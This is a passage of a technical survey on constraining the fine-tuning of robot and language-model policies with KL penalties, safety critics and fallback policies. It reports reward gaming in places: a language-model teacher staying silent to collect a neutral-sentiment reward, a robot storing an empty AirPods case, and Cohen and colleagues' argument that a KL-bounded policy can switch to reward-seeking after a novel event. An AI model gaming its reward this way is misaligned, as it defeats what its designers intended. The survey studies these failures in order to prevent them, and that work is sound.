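Many methods hold the policy close to a learned imitator instead of the demonstrator. Suppose that in some state the demonstrator τ never swings the arm backwards, but the imitator β does so 1% of the time and otherwise matches τ. The imitator looks accurate because D_KL(τ‖β) = log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats. Cloning keeps D_KL(τ‖β) small, but this divergence hardly penalises a little probability on actions the demonstrator avoids. A policy π that copies the imitator exactly has D_KL(π‖β) = 0, but D_KL(π‖τ) is infinite because π sometimes swings the arm backwards. Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to show that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the person being imitated.

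Their main argument is about unfamiliar situations. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any model of the demonstrator and alter it so that it behaves as before until some new event E occurs, and from then on seeks nearly the highest possible reward.
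2. Since E has never occurred, both versions fit the recordings equally well, and the data can't rule out the altered one.
3. If the alteration makes the program Δ bits longer, the altered version keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
4. After E, a policy can therefore switch to seeking reward at a total cost of about 0.69Δ nats, however long it continues.

The switch is harmful if the reward differs from what the designers want, for example when a policy earns full reward by tearing the drawer out of its cabinet. More demonstrations help very little because, although they make some events familiar, simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows extraordinarily slowly.

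Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument by fine-tuning a language model to play a teacher, with rewards for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The divergence budget was 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. The model learned to stay silent much of the time, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came early, when the model switched to silence, and staying silent then added little. With a budget of 10 nats, a model can always do something that the imitator does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave this way, so the model had probably moved further from human behaviour than its budget suggests.

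No practical system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the experiment involved no robots and did not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple. But the example of the backward swing does not depend on the idealised theory. When a robot meets an object or a position that the demonstrations lack, its imitator has to extrapolate, and how well a KL penalty protects the robot depends on how good that extrapolation is.

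Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. If three models give the backward swing probabilities of 5%, 1% and zero, the cautious imitator gives it zero. Its probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the robot asks a person for help. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, any policy that stays within a given divergence budget of this imitator also stays within that budget of the demonstrator. There is no practical way to compute the cautious imitator yet.

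### Predicting failures before they happen

Uni-O4's clipped updates keep each version of the policy close to the last. Li, Lei and colleagues (*Failure-Aware RL*, 2026) found that a robot fine-tuned this way still often pushed objects out of reach or into walls, and a person had to step in. Their method, FARL, keeps Uni-O4's updates and adds two components that are trained before online fine-tuning and then frozen.

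A world model predicts how the state will change over the next few steps and whether a failure will occur. Before each action, it simulates H steps of the task policy and computes

C_H = Σ γ_riskⁱ × P(failure i steps ahead),

where γ_risk makes later failures count for less. If C_H is above a threshold, a recovery policy acts instead. It has learned from demonstrations of backing away from trouble.

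A Franka arm was trained on three tasks for 50 episodes each: pushing an object past a wall, pushing an object while a person moved an obstacle, and kicking a ball across uneven turf. FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average compared with Uni-O4. This counts each failed step, so one long collision may count several times. Li and colleagues also report an 11.3% improvement in performance, which is FARL's average gain over its own starting return. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 gained 15%. FARL still finished with a higher return on two of the three tasks, partly because it started higher.

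In simulation, FARL reduced failed episodes by an average of 43.6% over four tasks and a million steps of practice. Between 879 and 3,393 episodes per task still failed, which would be far too many on most hardware. Replacing the world model with a simpler critic that estimated the probability of failure directly raised failures on the ball-kicking task from 879 to 1,687.

All this requires data that ordinary demonstrations don't include. Each simulated task used 20 task demonstrations, 120 recovery demonstrations, and between 20,000 and 200,000 transitions from sequences that ended in failure. On the Franka arm, a person needed 30 to 60 minutes per task to record all three kinds. They had to steer the arm into failures on purpose, which is reasonable when an object is only assumed to be fragile but harder to justify with real glass.

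Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained policies with three standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning. One of these, PPO-Lagrangian, subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight by dual descent. The table gives average returns after fine-tuning.

| Method | Push within bounds | Kick within bounds | Push past a wall | Push past a vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
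| FARL | 4,594 | 2,277 | 3,220 | 1,227 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 421 | 405 | 269 | 544 |
| P3O | 95 | 599 | −279 | 456 |
| CPO | 156 | 693 | −995 | 47 |

Li and colleagues suspect that these methods change the policy in ways that waste its pretraining. The comparison covers only returns, so the constrained methods may have failed more often than FARL or become too cautious to do the task. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports both problems with Lagrangian fine-tuning of large robot models. Its method trains the policy to seek reward only where a safety critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and to recover elsewhere. This cut the total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method.

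### When the safety critic is wrong

A critic that predicts harm can extrapolate as badly as one that predicts reward. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) therefore train a safety critic that estimates both the risk and its own uncertainty. A recovery policy takes over if either estimate is too high. They train this policy on 200 human demonstrations with TD3+BC, whose imitation penalty keeps it close to the demonstrated recoveries.

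Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on a Franka arm that learned to insert a USB connector without hitting a motherboard or pressing too hard. Each method had three training sessions of three hours. SERL, which has no safety filter, averaged 56 unsafe events per session. A penalty on cost reduced this to 37, a recovery policy with an ordinary safety critic to 35, and SEVI to 15. SEVI also had the highest final success rate, 83% compared with 71% for SERL. But when distracting objects and rearranged cables changed the scene, its critic detected only 57% of unsafe attempts, down from 82% in familiar scenes. Shithil and Liu don't claim that SEVI can rule out violations.

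The recovery policy can fail too. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated walker fell about 116,000 times in 8 million steps, even though its recovery controller caught 58% of falls. The paper describes its method as no substitute for emergency stops, human supervision or formal validation.

One study suggests that limiting how much a policy changes can add to the protection from a filter. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-legged robot's policy by freezing its weights and learning a rank-1 correction for each layer, the simplest matrix that can change the layer's output. A filter with hand-set limits on the body's tilt handed control to a recovery policy when necessary. With ordinary fine-tuning, the robot failed an average of 14.25 times while learning to trot and 69 times while learning to jump. The filter reduced these averages to 7.5 and 17.5, and the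 rank-1 correction with the filter reduced them to 0 and 2. The paper's text gives 27 where its table has 17.5, and the paper does not make clear whether these failures happened in simulation. No run used the rank-1 correction without the filter, so its separate effect is unknown.

### A safety layer built from known limits

If engineers can write down the dangerous regions, the robot doesn't need examples of failure. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) tested this on air hockey in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned Octo, a general-purpose pretrained policy, to hit a puck by imitating safe demonstrations. Imitation was the only training objective, so this is about as strongly as training can push a policy to stay close to safe behaviour. Octo still broke the limits on the arm's position, and the violations grew with further training. Adding a safety layer called ATACOM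 after the policy stopped the violations.

The increase in violations is less certain than the violations themselves. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper by the same team, repeats the test in simulation with 500 episodes for each stage of training. Octo again broke the limits throughout, but this paper does not report an increase. The longer paper also describes Octo without the layer as too dangerous for the physical table, although the first paper reports running its tests there.

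ATACOM works with limits in the form g(x) ≤ 0. To keep the hand above a height z_low, for instance, g is z_low − z. The layer turns the policy's action a into

a_safe = a_drift(s) + a_err(s) + B(s)a.

The matrix B(s) reshapes the action so that the arm moves along the boundary of the safe region instead of crossing it. Near the table, it removes the downward part of a movement and keeps the sideways part. The term a_drift compensates for motion that the robot's dynamics would produce anyway, and a_err pushes the arm back if a disturbance carries it past a limit. The layer can update these terms 60 times per second, while the policy chooses 15 actions per second.

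The longer paper also tested π0, a large pretrained policy, on a Franka arm. After π0 was fine-tuned on 300 safe demonstrations, the arm often hit the table while picking up fruit and knocked over obstacles in harder tasks. With ATACOM every trajectory was safe, and the average time for a successful attempt rose only from 23 to 25 seconds. The success rate improved on the easiest task, because a hand that doesn't hit the table is better placed to grasp, but fell on the hardest task, where the robot had to avoid up to three obstacles.

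The layer's guarantee depends on an accurate model of the robot, knowledge of its state, and limits that can be written as smooth formulas. For the Franka tasks, the team used several depth cameras and drew the boxes around obstacles by hand. ATACOM can keep an arm away from a marked box, but it can't protect against a hazard nobody has described, such as squeezing a soft fruit too hard. A robot may also avoid collisions but fail to finish its task. *VLA-Stem* (2026), which adds a learned avoidance controller to a frozen policy, completed 52.8% of simulated tasks without a collision, against 23.7% for the next best safety method.

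### A conservative policy to fall back on

An earlier policy can also protect the robot without serving as a model to imitate. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, begin with a prior policy that is safe but not very good, trained on recorded data or in a simulator. Their method, SOOPER, lets a new policy act as long as the prior could still take over without exceeding the cost budget d. At each step, the robot computes

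Φ = cost so far + γᵗ Q_c(s,a),

where Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action a and following the prior afterwards. If Φ is below d, the robot takes the action; otherwise the prior acts. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the learned model of the robot's dynamics is uncertain. With d = 1, a cost so far of 0.4, a predicted further cost of 0.3 and an uncertainty penalty of 0.4 (ignoring discounting), Φ is 1.1 and the prior acts. After more practice in that region, the penalty might fall to 0.1 and the same action would be allowed.

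The new policy trains inside the learned model, where its mistakes damage nothing. A simulated attempt ends as soon as the prior would have to take over, and the final reward is a cautious estimate of the return the prior would get from there. The new policy therefore benefits from avoiding a takeover only when it can do better than the prior. It can move any distance from the prior, provided the predicted cost stays within the limit.

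Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within d in every episode of training. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The prior satisfies the cost limit under every model of the dynamics that is plausible at the start. From any state, its expected cost is also no higher than that of the best permitted policy.
- The true dynamics stay within the learned model's range of uncertainty.
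- The dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known bounds on how fast.
- Random disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution.

The assumption about the prior is hard to meet, because the new policy may bring the robot to states from which the prior has never had to recover. A policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations may not meet it. The guarantee also covers only the average discounted cost, so individual attempts can still go wrong. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts for 13% as much as one at the start.

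In simulation, SOOPER stayed within its cost limits on all five tasks where the dynamics differed from those in pretraining, and on a navigation task that started from a policy trained on 2 million recorded transitions. In the hardware test, a small remote-controlled race car making 60 decisions per second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car's return roughly doubled while its average cost stayed within the limit. The proof doesn't strictly apply to the car, because the practical version of SOOPER approximates the model's uncertainty using the disagreement among several neural networks.

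## Constraints used to fine-tune large pretrained policies on physical robots

The systems that now fine-tune large pretrained policies on real robots mostly rely on a person to watch and take over when necessary, with no separate safety layer. They also limit how far the policy may diverge from its pretrained version. AWAC's 2020 robot tests used small policies that output 3 to 19 numbers at a time, whereas most of the newer systems start from a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

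A VLA model receives camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and outputs actions. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts: a vision-language model that turns the inputs into a sequence of vectors, and an action expert, usually a flow or diffusion network, that uses those vectors to turn noise into actions. The model outputs actions in chunks, each covering several time steps. The paper's model, π0.6, outputs chunks of 50 steps with 14 numbers per step, or one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first part of a chunk, for example 20 steps, before it runs the model again.

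A fixed divergence budget allows a smaller average shift per coordinate when action chunks are long. Shifting one coordinate of a Gaussian policy by a tenth of its standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.005 nats. The same shift in every coordinate gives 0.015 nats for the drawer robot's three-number action and 3.5 nats for a chunk of 700 numbers. None of the six systems compared below measures a KL divergence during training.

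### Labelling recorded actions as good or poor

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, fine-tune a whole VLA model with a method called RECAP. It is close to weighted imitation, but it keeps the poor actions and labels them. One round works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and may take over to correct mistakes.
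2. A value network V learns from all the data so far to predict the number of steps left until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The program estimates the advantage A of each recorded action from the rewards that followed and the change in V. It labels the action positive if A exceeds a threshold A₀. Human corrections always get a positive label.
4. The VLA model learns to imitate all the actions, with the label I as an extra text input that the program sometimes leaves out.

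The actor therefore maximises E[log π(a|s,I)], with the usual flow loss in place of the logarithm for continuous actions. When the robot acts, the label is always positive. If the network fits the data perfectly and A depends only on the state and action, the resulting policy is

π(a|s, positive) = πβ(a|s) / P(positive|s) where A > A₀, and 0 elsewhere.

RECAP has the same target policy as critic regularized regression with binary weights, which is the data policy restricted to actions whose estimated advantage exceeds a threshold A₀. The target's divergence from the data policy is log(1/P(positive|s)), where P(positive|s) is the probability that an action from the data policy passes the threshold in state s, so the threshold sets the divergence. If 70% of the actions in every state pass, the divergence is 0.36 nats, and if 30% pass, it is 1.20 nats, however much the value network overrates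 any of them. Amin and colleagues choose A₀ for each task. In pretraining they set it at the "30% percentile" of predicted values, which suggests that about 70% pass. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reimplemented RECAP for a comparison in *Learning while Deploying* and let 30% pass.

The reference πβ is a growing mixture of human behaviour and all earlier policies. However, each round of training starts from the pretrained model's parameters, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift.

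RECAP improved throughput, the number of successes per hour, by 50% on folding shirts and shorts. On box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and then rose to twice its original level. Throughput more than doubled on espresso making and on folding varied laundry, where the failure rate roughly halved.

Amin and colleagues also used two other methods, AWR and PPO, to train policies on RECAP's shirt-folding data. AWR's policies succeeded reasonably often but were slow. PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on each update, and it performed poorly with that limit. This is a rare comparison on physical robots of ways to limit the actor, but AWR started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, so the methods differed in more than the actor update.

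For flow policies, *RoboFFT* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces PPO's probability ratio with exp(old flow loss − new flow loss), where both losses use the same action and noise. This allows clipping updates relative to the previous policy without computing a probability. In simulation, the method improved π0, a 3.3-billion-parameter VLA model.

### Staying near a proposed or recorded action

Xu and colleagues freeze the VLA model and train a small actor beside it. They compress the model's internal features into one vector, the RL token, which serves as the actor's view of the scene. The actor also receives the first ten steps of the chunk that the VLA model proposes, ã, and outputs its own version, a, of the same 140 numbers. It maximises

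E[Q(s,a) − α‖a − ã‖²], with ã from the frozen VLA model.

This is an explicit penalty like FQL's, so a steeper critic moves the best chunk further from the proposal. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. If the critic's estimates also stay between 0 and 1, changing the chunk can raise the estimate by at most 1, so the best chunk lies within 1/√α of the proposal. The paper doesn't give α, but a value of 1 would limit the root-mean-square change to 0.085 per number in the chunk.

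When a person takes over, their action replaces ã in the buffer, so the penalty pulls the actor towards the correction. The small actor controls only the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of each task, such as inserting a plug, and the VLA model does the rest. The system therefore limits when the new policy acts as well as how far it diverges.

Success at driving a screw rose from 20% to 65%. On the easier tasks of plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable, the robot completed the critical phase about three times as fast. Half of its Ethernet insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The penalty allowed new behaviour, since the robot learned to press and wiggle the connector, which no demonstrator had done.

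*ConRFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, penalises the distance to recorded actions instead. Half of each online batch comes from 20 to 30 demonstrations and half from the robot's own practice. During online training, Chen and colleagues typically give the imitation term less weight and the critic's value more, but they keep some imitation to prevent sudden unsafe changes. Success at opening a drawer rose from 30% to 100% in 15 minutes. RL-100, another system from 2025, is a less direct comparison because Xu and colleagues group it with methods that usually train small policies from scratch.

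Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FlowDPG*, train the flow policy itself, but fix the length of the critic's push. FlowDPG adds a second target to the usual one of flow training, u = a − z:

1. From an intermediate point at time t, estimate the finished action with one network evaluation.
2. Move this estimate along the critic's gradient by c‖u‖, where c is a constant.
3. Train the network towards the direction that leads to the moved action, with weight w, and towards u, with weight 1 − w.

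The two targets balance where the network's output differs from u by

wc‖u‖ / (1 − w + wt).

At w = 0.5, the shift is between half and all of the critic's push. Another loss term, which keeps the estimate in step 1 accurate, reduces the shift. The critic's steepness doesn't affect the size of the shift, but a gradient that points the wrong way still moves the policy just as far. The imitation target uses only demonstrations and successful attempts, whereas the reference in ConRFT can also include the robot's failures.

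When two robot arms had to put a pair of AirPods into their case, FlowDPG raised the success rate from 64% with the cloned policy to 92%. Shi and colleagues found that, at 80 states from the demonstrations, the average distance between the policy's actions and nearby demonstrated ones rose only from 9.93 to 10.02, while the critic's estimate of their value rose from 32.8 to 37.7. A large gain in success can therefore come with little extra distance from the data, at least in demonstrated states. The higher value estimate is weaker evidence of improvement, because training had optimised the policy against the same critic.

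### A frozen reference for a fleet of sixteen robots

Wang and colleagues fine-tune one policy for eight tasks at once, using 16 two-armed robots that send their attempts to a central computer. Their system, Learning While Deploying (LWD), trains the policy with QAM. The reference is a flow policy cloned from 337 hours of demonstrations that stays frozen through offline and online training. The temperature is λ = 2 for every task.

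This is a tight limit. The reward is again 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the true values in any state lie between 0 and 1 and have a variance of at most 1/4. By the earlier formula relating divergence to λ, QAM's target policy π\* then diverges from the reference by at most 1/(8λ²), or about 0.03 nats per chunk. But a five-minute task with one chunk per second has 300 decisions, so the total for an attempt could reach about 9 nats. The network may also move further from the reference than π\* does, because it learns from the critic's gradient and only approximates the target. The tight limit may help explain why Wang and colleagues do not report the collapse seen with QAM at fixed temperatures in TRQAM's experiments.

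The average score over the eight tasks was 0.76 for the cloned policy, 0.88 after offline reinforcement learning and 0.95 after online training with LWD. On tasks that take several minutes, such as brewing tea and mixing a cocktail, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.79 and then to 0.91. RECAP reached 0.85 over all eight tasks, although it had two rounds of about 60 robot-hours and LWD had one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because LWD also used a different critic and recordings of people deliberately exploring failures.

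### Bounded corrections to a model that keeps learning

*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) applies EXPO to the VLA model π0.5, so the critic chooses among eight proposed chunks and their eight corrected versions. It sets the bound on each correction, Φ, to 0.05 for precise tasks such as inserting a plug and to 0.2 for tasks such as flipping a toy egg.

The actions are velocities, so corrections in the same direction add up. If full speed is 1 and the robot executes eight steps per chunk, a bound of 0.05 allows corrections to add up to 0.4 times the distance the robot covers in one full-speed step, and a bound of 0.2 allows up to 1.6 times that distance.

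The VLA model also continues to imitate the actions in the buffer, which moves the reference. Once a corrected action is in the buffer, the model can learn to output it, and the next correction of up to Φ starts from that action. In the simulations of Islam and colleagues, continued imitation made performance collapse after they discarded the original recordings. Here it helped, and a version with a frozen VLA model did not reach the same success rate in the same amount of practice. The conditions were milder, because the demonstrations stayed in the buffer, people added corrections and practice lasted at most 20,000 steps.

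The final policies succeeded in all 30 trials on each of the eight tasks after an average of 19 minutes of online data. With only 30 trials per task, the true success rate on each task could still be about 90%.

### The six systems side by side

| System | Actor update | Reference | Strength of the limit | Online robot data | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Imitation with advantage labels | All data so far | Threshold A₀, set per task | Shirts: 600 attempts; boxes: 1,920 | Throughput up 50% on shirts, doubled on boxes |
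| RL Token | Q minus squared distance | Frozen model's proposal or a human correction | α, value not given | 15 minutes to 5 hours per task | Screw task: 20% to 65% |
| ConRFT | Q minus imitation loss | Demonstrations and online data | Imitation weight lowered online | 15 to 90 minutes per task | Eight tasks: 39% to 96% |
| FlowDPG | Imitation plus a push of fixed relative length | Demonstrations and successful attempts | w and c, values not given | Amount not given | AirPods: 64% to 88% offline, 92% online |
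| LWD | QAM | Frozen cloned policy | λ = 2 for all tasks | About 60 robot-hours in total | Eight tasks: 0.76 to 0.88 offline, 0.95 online |
| EXPO-FT | Best of 16 original and corrected chunks | Model that keeps learning by imitation | Φ = 0.05 or 0.2, set per task | 14 to 35 minutes per task | Eight tasks: 68% to 100% |

The results can't be compared across rows because the tasks, robots and scoring differ. For example, LWD gives half credit on its longer tasks for a step that needed a second try.

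### Tests that change the constraint

Xu and colleagues tested the penalty most directly by setting its weight, α, to zero on the Ethernet task, so that the actor followed the critic alone. This reduced performance more than removing any of the other three components they tested. The actor still received the VLA model's proposal as an input, so the drop came from losing the penalty itself. But they ran this test on only one task and compared the chosen α only with zero, so a weaker penalty might have worked as well or better.

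When Shi and colleagues removed the rule that fixes the size of the critic's update, the size depended on the critic's slope, the training loss oscillated, and success on the AirPods task fell from 92% to 76%. If they tested each version on 25 cases, as in their main comparison, the gap is four cases, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much in about one comparison in six. The oscillation in the training loss is therefore stronger evidence than the drop in success.

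Other settings remain untested. Dong and colleagues did not vary Φ, Wang and colleagues did not vary λ or the reference, and Shi and colleagues did not vary the weight of FlowDPG's imitation target. RECAP's main experiments replace the whole actor update but do not vary A₀.

Shi and colleagues also compared nine methods on the AirPods task, using the same network design, rewards and offline data. Out of 25 cases, the cloned policy succeeded in 16, DSRL in 17, RECAP in 18, AWR in 19, RL Token and QAM in 20, and FlowDPG in 22. AWR's weighted imitation and RL Token's explicit penalty are only one case apart, so this comparison can't rank them. RECAP did no better than AWR here, whereas Amin and colleagues found that RECAP had a large advantage on shirts, though they measured throughput. All nine results come from offline training, although RL Token and DSRL are designed mainly for practice on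 the robot.

DSRL, which can only steer the noise of a frozen policy, did not do especially well in any of these comparisons. In the EXPO-FT experiments it averaged 19 successes in 30 trials over four tasks, about the same as the policy it started from. Xu and colleagues found that it matched their own method's success rate on the Ethernet task but gained much less speed. These results fit the objection that noise steering can't go far beyond what the pretrained policy already does. However, each team tested its own method against DSRL, and Dong and colleagues gave EXPO-FT human corrections that DSRL cannot use.

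### Corrections, rewards, chunks and resets

Human corrections speed up learning but do not account for all the gains. When Dong and colleagues removed them, EXPO-FT still succeeded in 30 of 30 trials but needed more practice. RECAP improved on shirts without any corrections. In the ConRFT experiments, HG-DAgger, which only imitates corrections, averaged 65% success, compared with 96% for ConRFT after the same number of online attempts. HG-DAgger reached 80% on the drawer task, so corrections alone can work fairly well on some tasks.

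Rewards and critics can matter at least as much as the constraint. FlowDPG normally uses a reward from a network that estimates progress and recognises the stages of the task. Replacing it with a reward given only at the end, under the same constraint, cut success on the AirPods task from 92% to 60%, below the cloned policy's rate. The robot often skipped the AirPods and put the empty case in its place, because a closed case looks much the same before and after the task. In LWD, replacing an IQL-style critic with one that predicts a distribution of values raised the online score on long tasks from 0.78 to 0.91, again under the same constraint.

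Chunk length has a separate effect. When Xu and colleagues made the actor choose one step at a time, it couldn't reliably match the original VLA model. At 50 decisions per second, the reward at the end of an attempt has to pass back through hundreds of critic updates. That version also lacked the RL token, because the VLA model is too slow to run at every step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chunk length. Chunks can also be too long. EXPO-FT did worse when the robot replanned every 16 steps than when it replanned every 4 or 8, because it reacted later to its own errors.

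Resets determine which states the robot practises in. In RL Token's controlled tests, each attempt began just before the critical phase, such as with the zip tie already in the robot's grippers. Success rates were lower when the robot performed the whole task, because errors in the earlier steps left it in more varied positions. A limit on policy divergence that works after careful resets may therefore be too loose or too tight in ordinary use.

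### Why hardware trials rarely isolate the constraint

A proper test would vary only the strength of the limit and repeat each setting. With five strengths and three runs of each, testing LWD would take 15 runs of 60 robot-hours each, or 900 robot-hours in total. Its 16 robots would have to run continuously for about 56 hours. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training with up to 96 robots, which could collect the same amount of data in under ten hours, but few laboratories have such a fleet.

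Testing a system that learns in minutes usually takes longer than the reported training time, which leaves out resets and other overhead. In the Ethernet experiment, collecting five minutes of data from the critical phase took about 40 minutes. A person also has to be present for most of that time to label attempts, reset the scene and take over when something goes wrong.

Researchers therefore tend to train each version once and spend the remaining time on evaluation. Shi and colleagues, for example, repeated their main comparison with 50 attempts per method, ten at each of five checkpoints, but all five came from the same training run. Their error bars measure how much the policy varied within that run, but not how much results would vary between runs.

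Human supervision can also hide the harm a loose limit would cause. Suppose a tightly limited policy would jam a plug in 10 of 100 attempts and a loosely limited one in 30, and a person prevents nine jams out of ten. The log would then contain one jam for the tight limit and three for the loose one, a difference that could easily be chance. The loosely limited policy would also have 27 expert corrections to learn from instead of 9, and may even finish with the higher success rate. Dong and colleagues plot how often people intervened during training, which makes this effect easier to detect. To separate the effect of the limit from that of the corrections, an experiment would have to compare different limits with the same number of corrections, or count every intervention as a failure.
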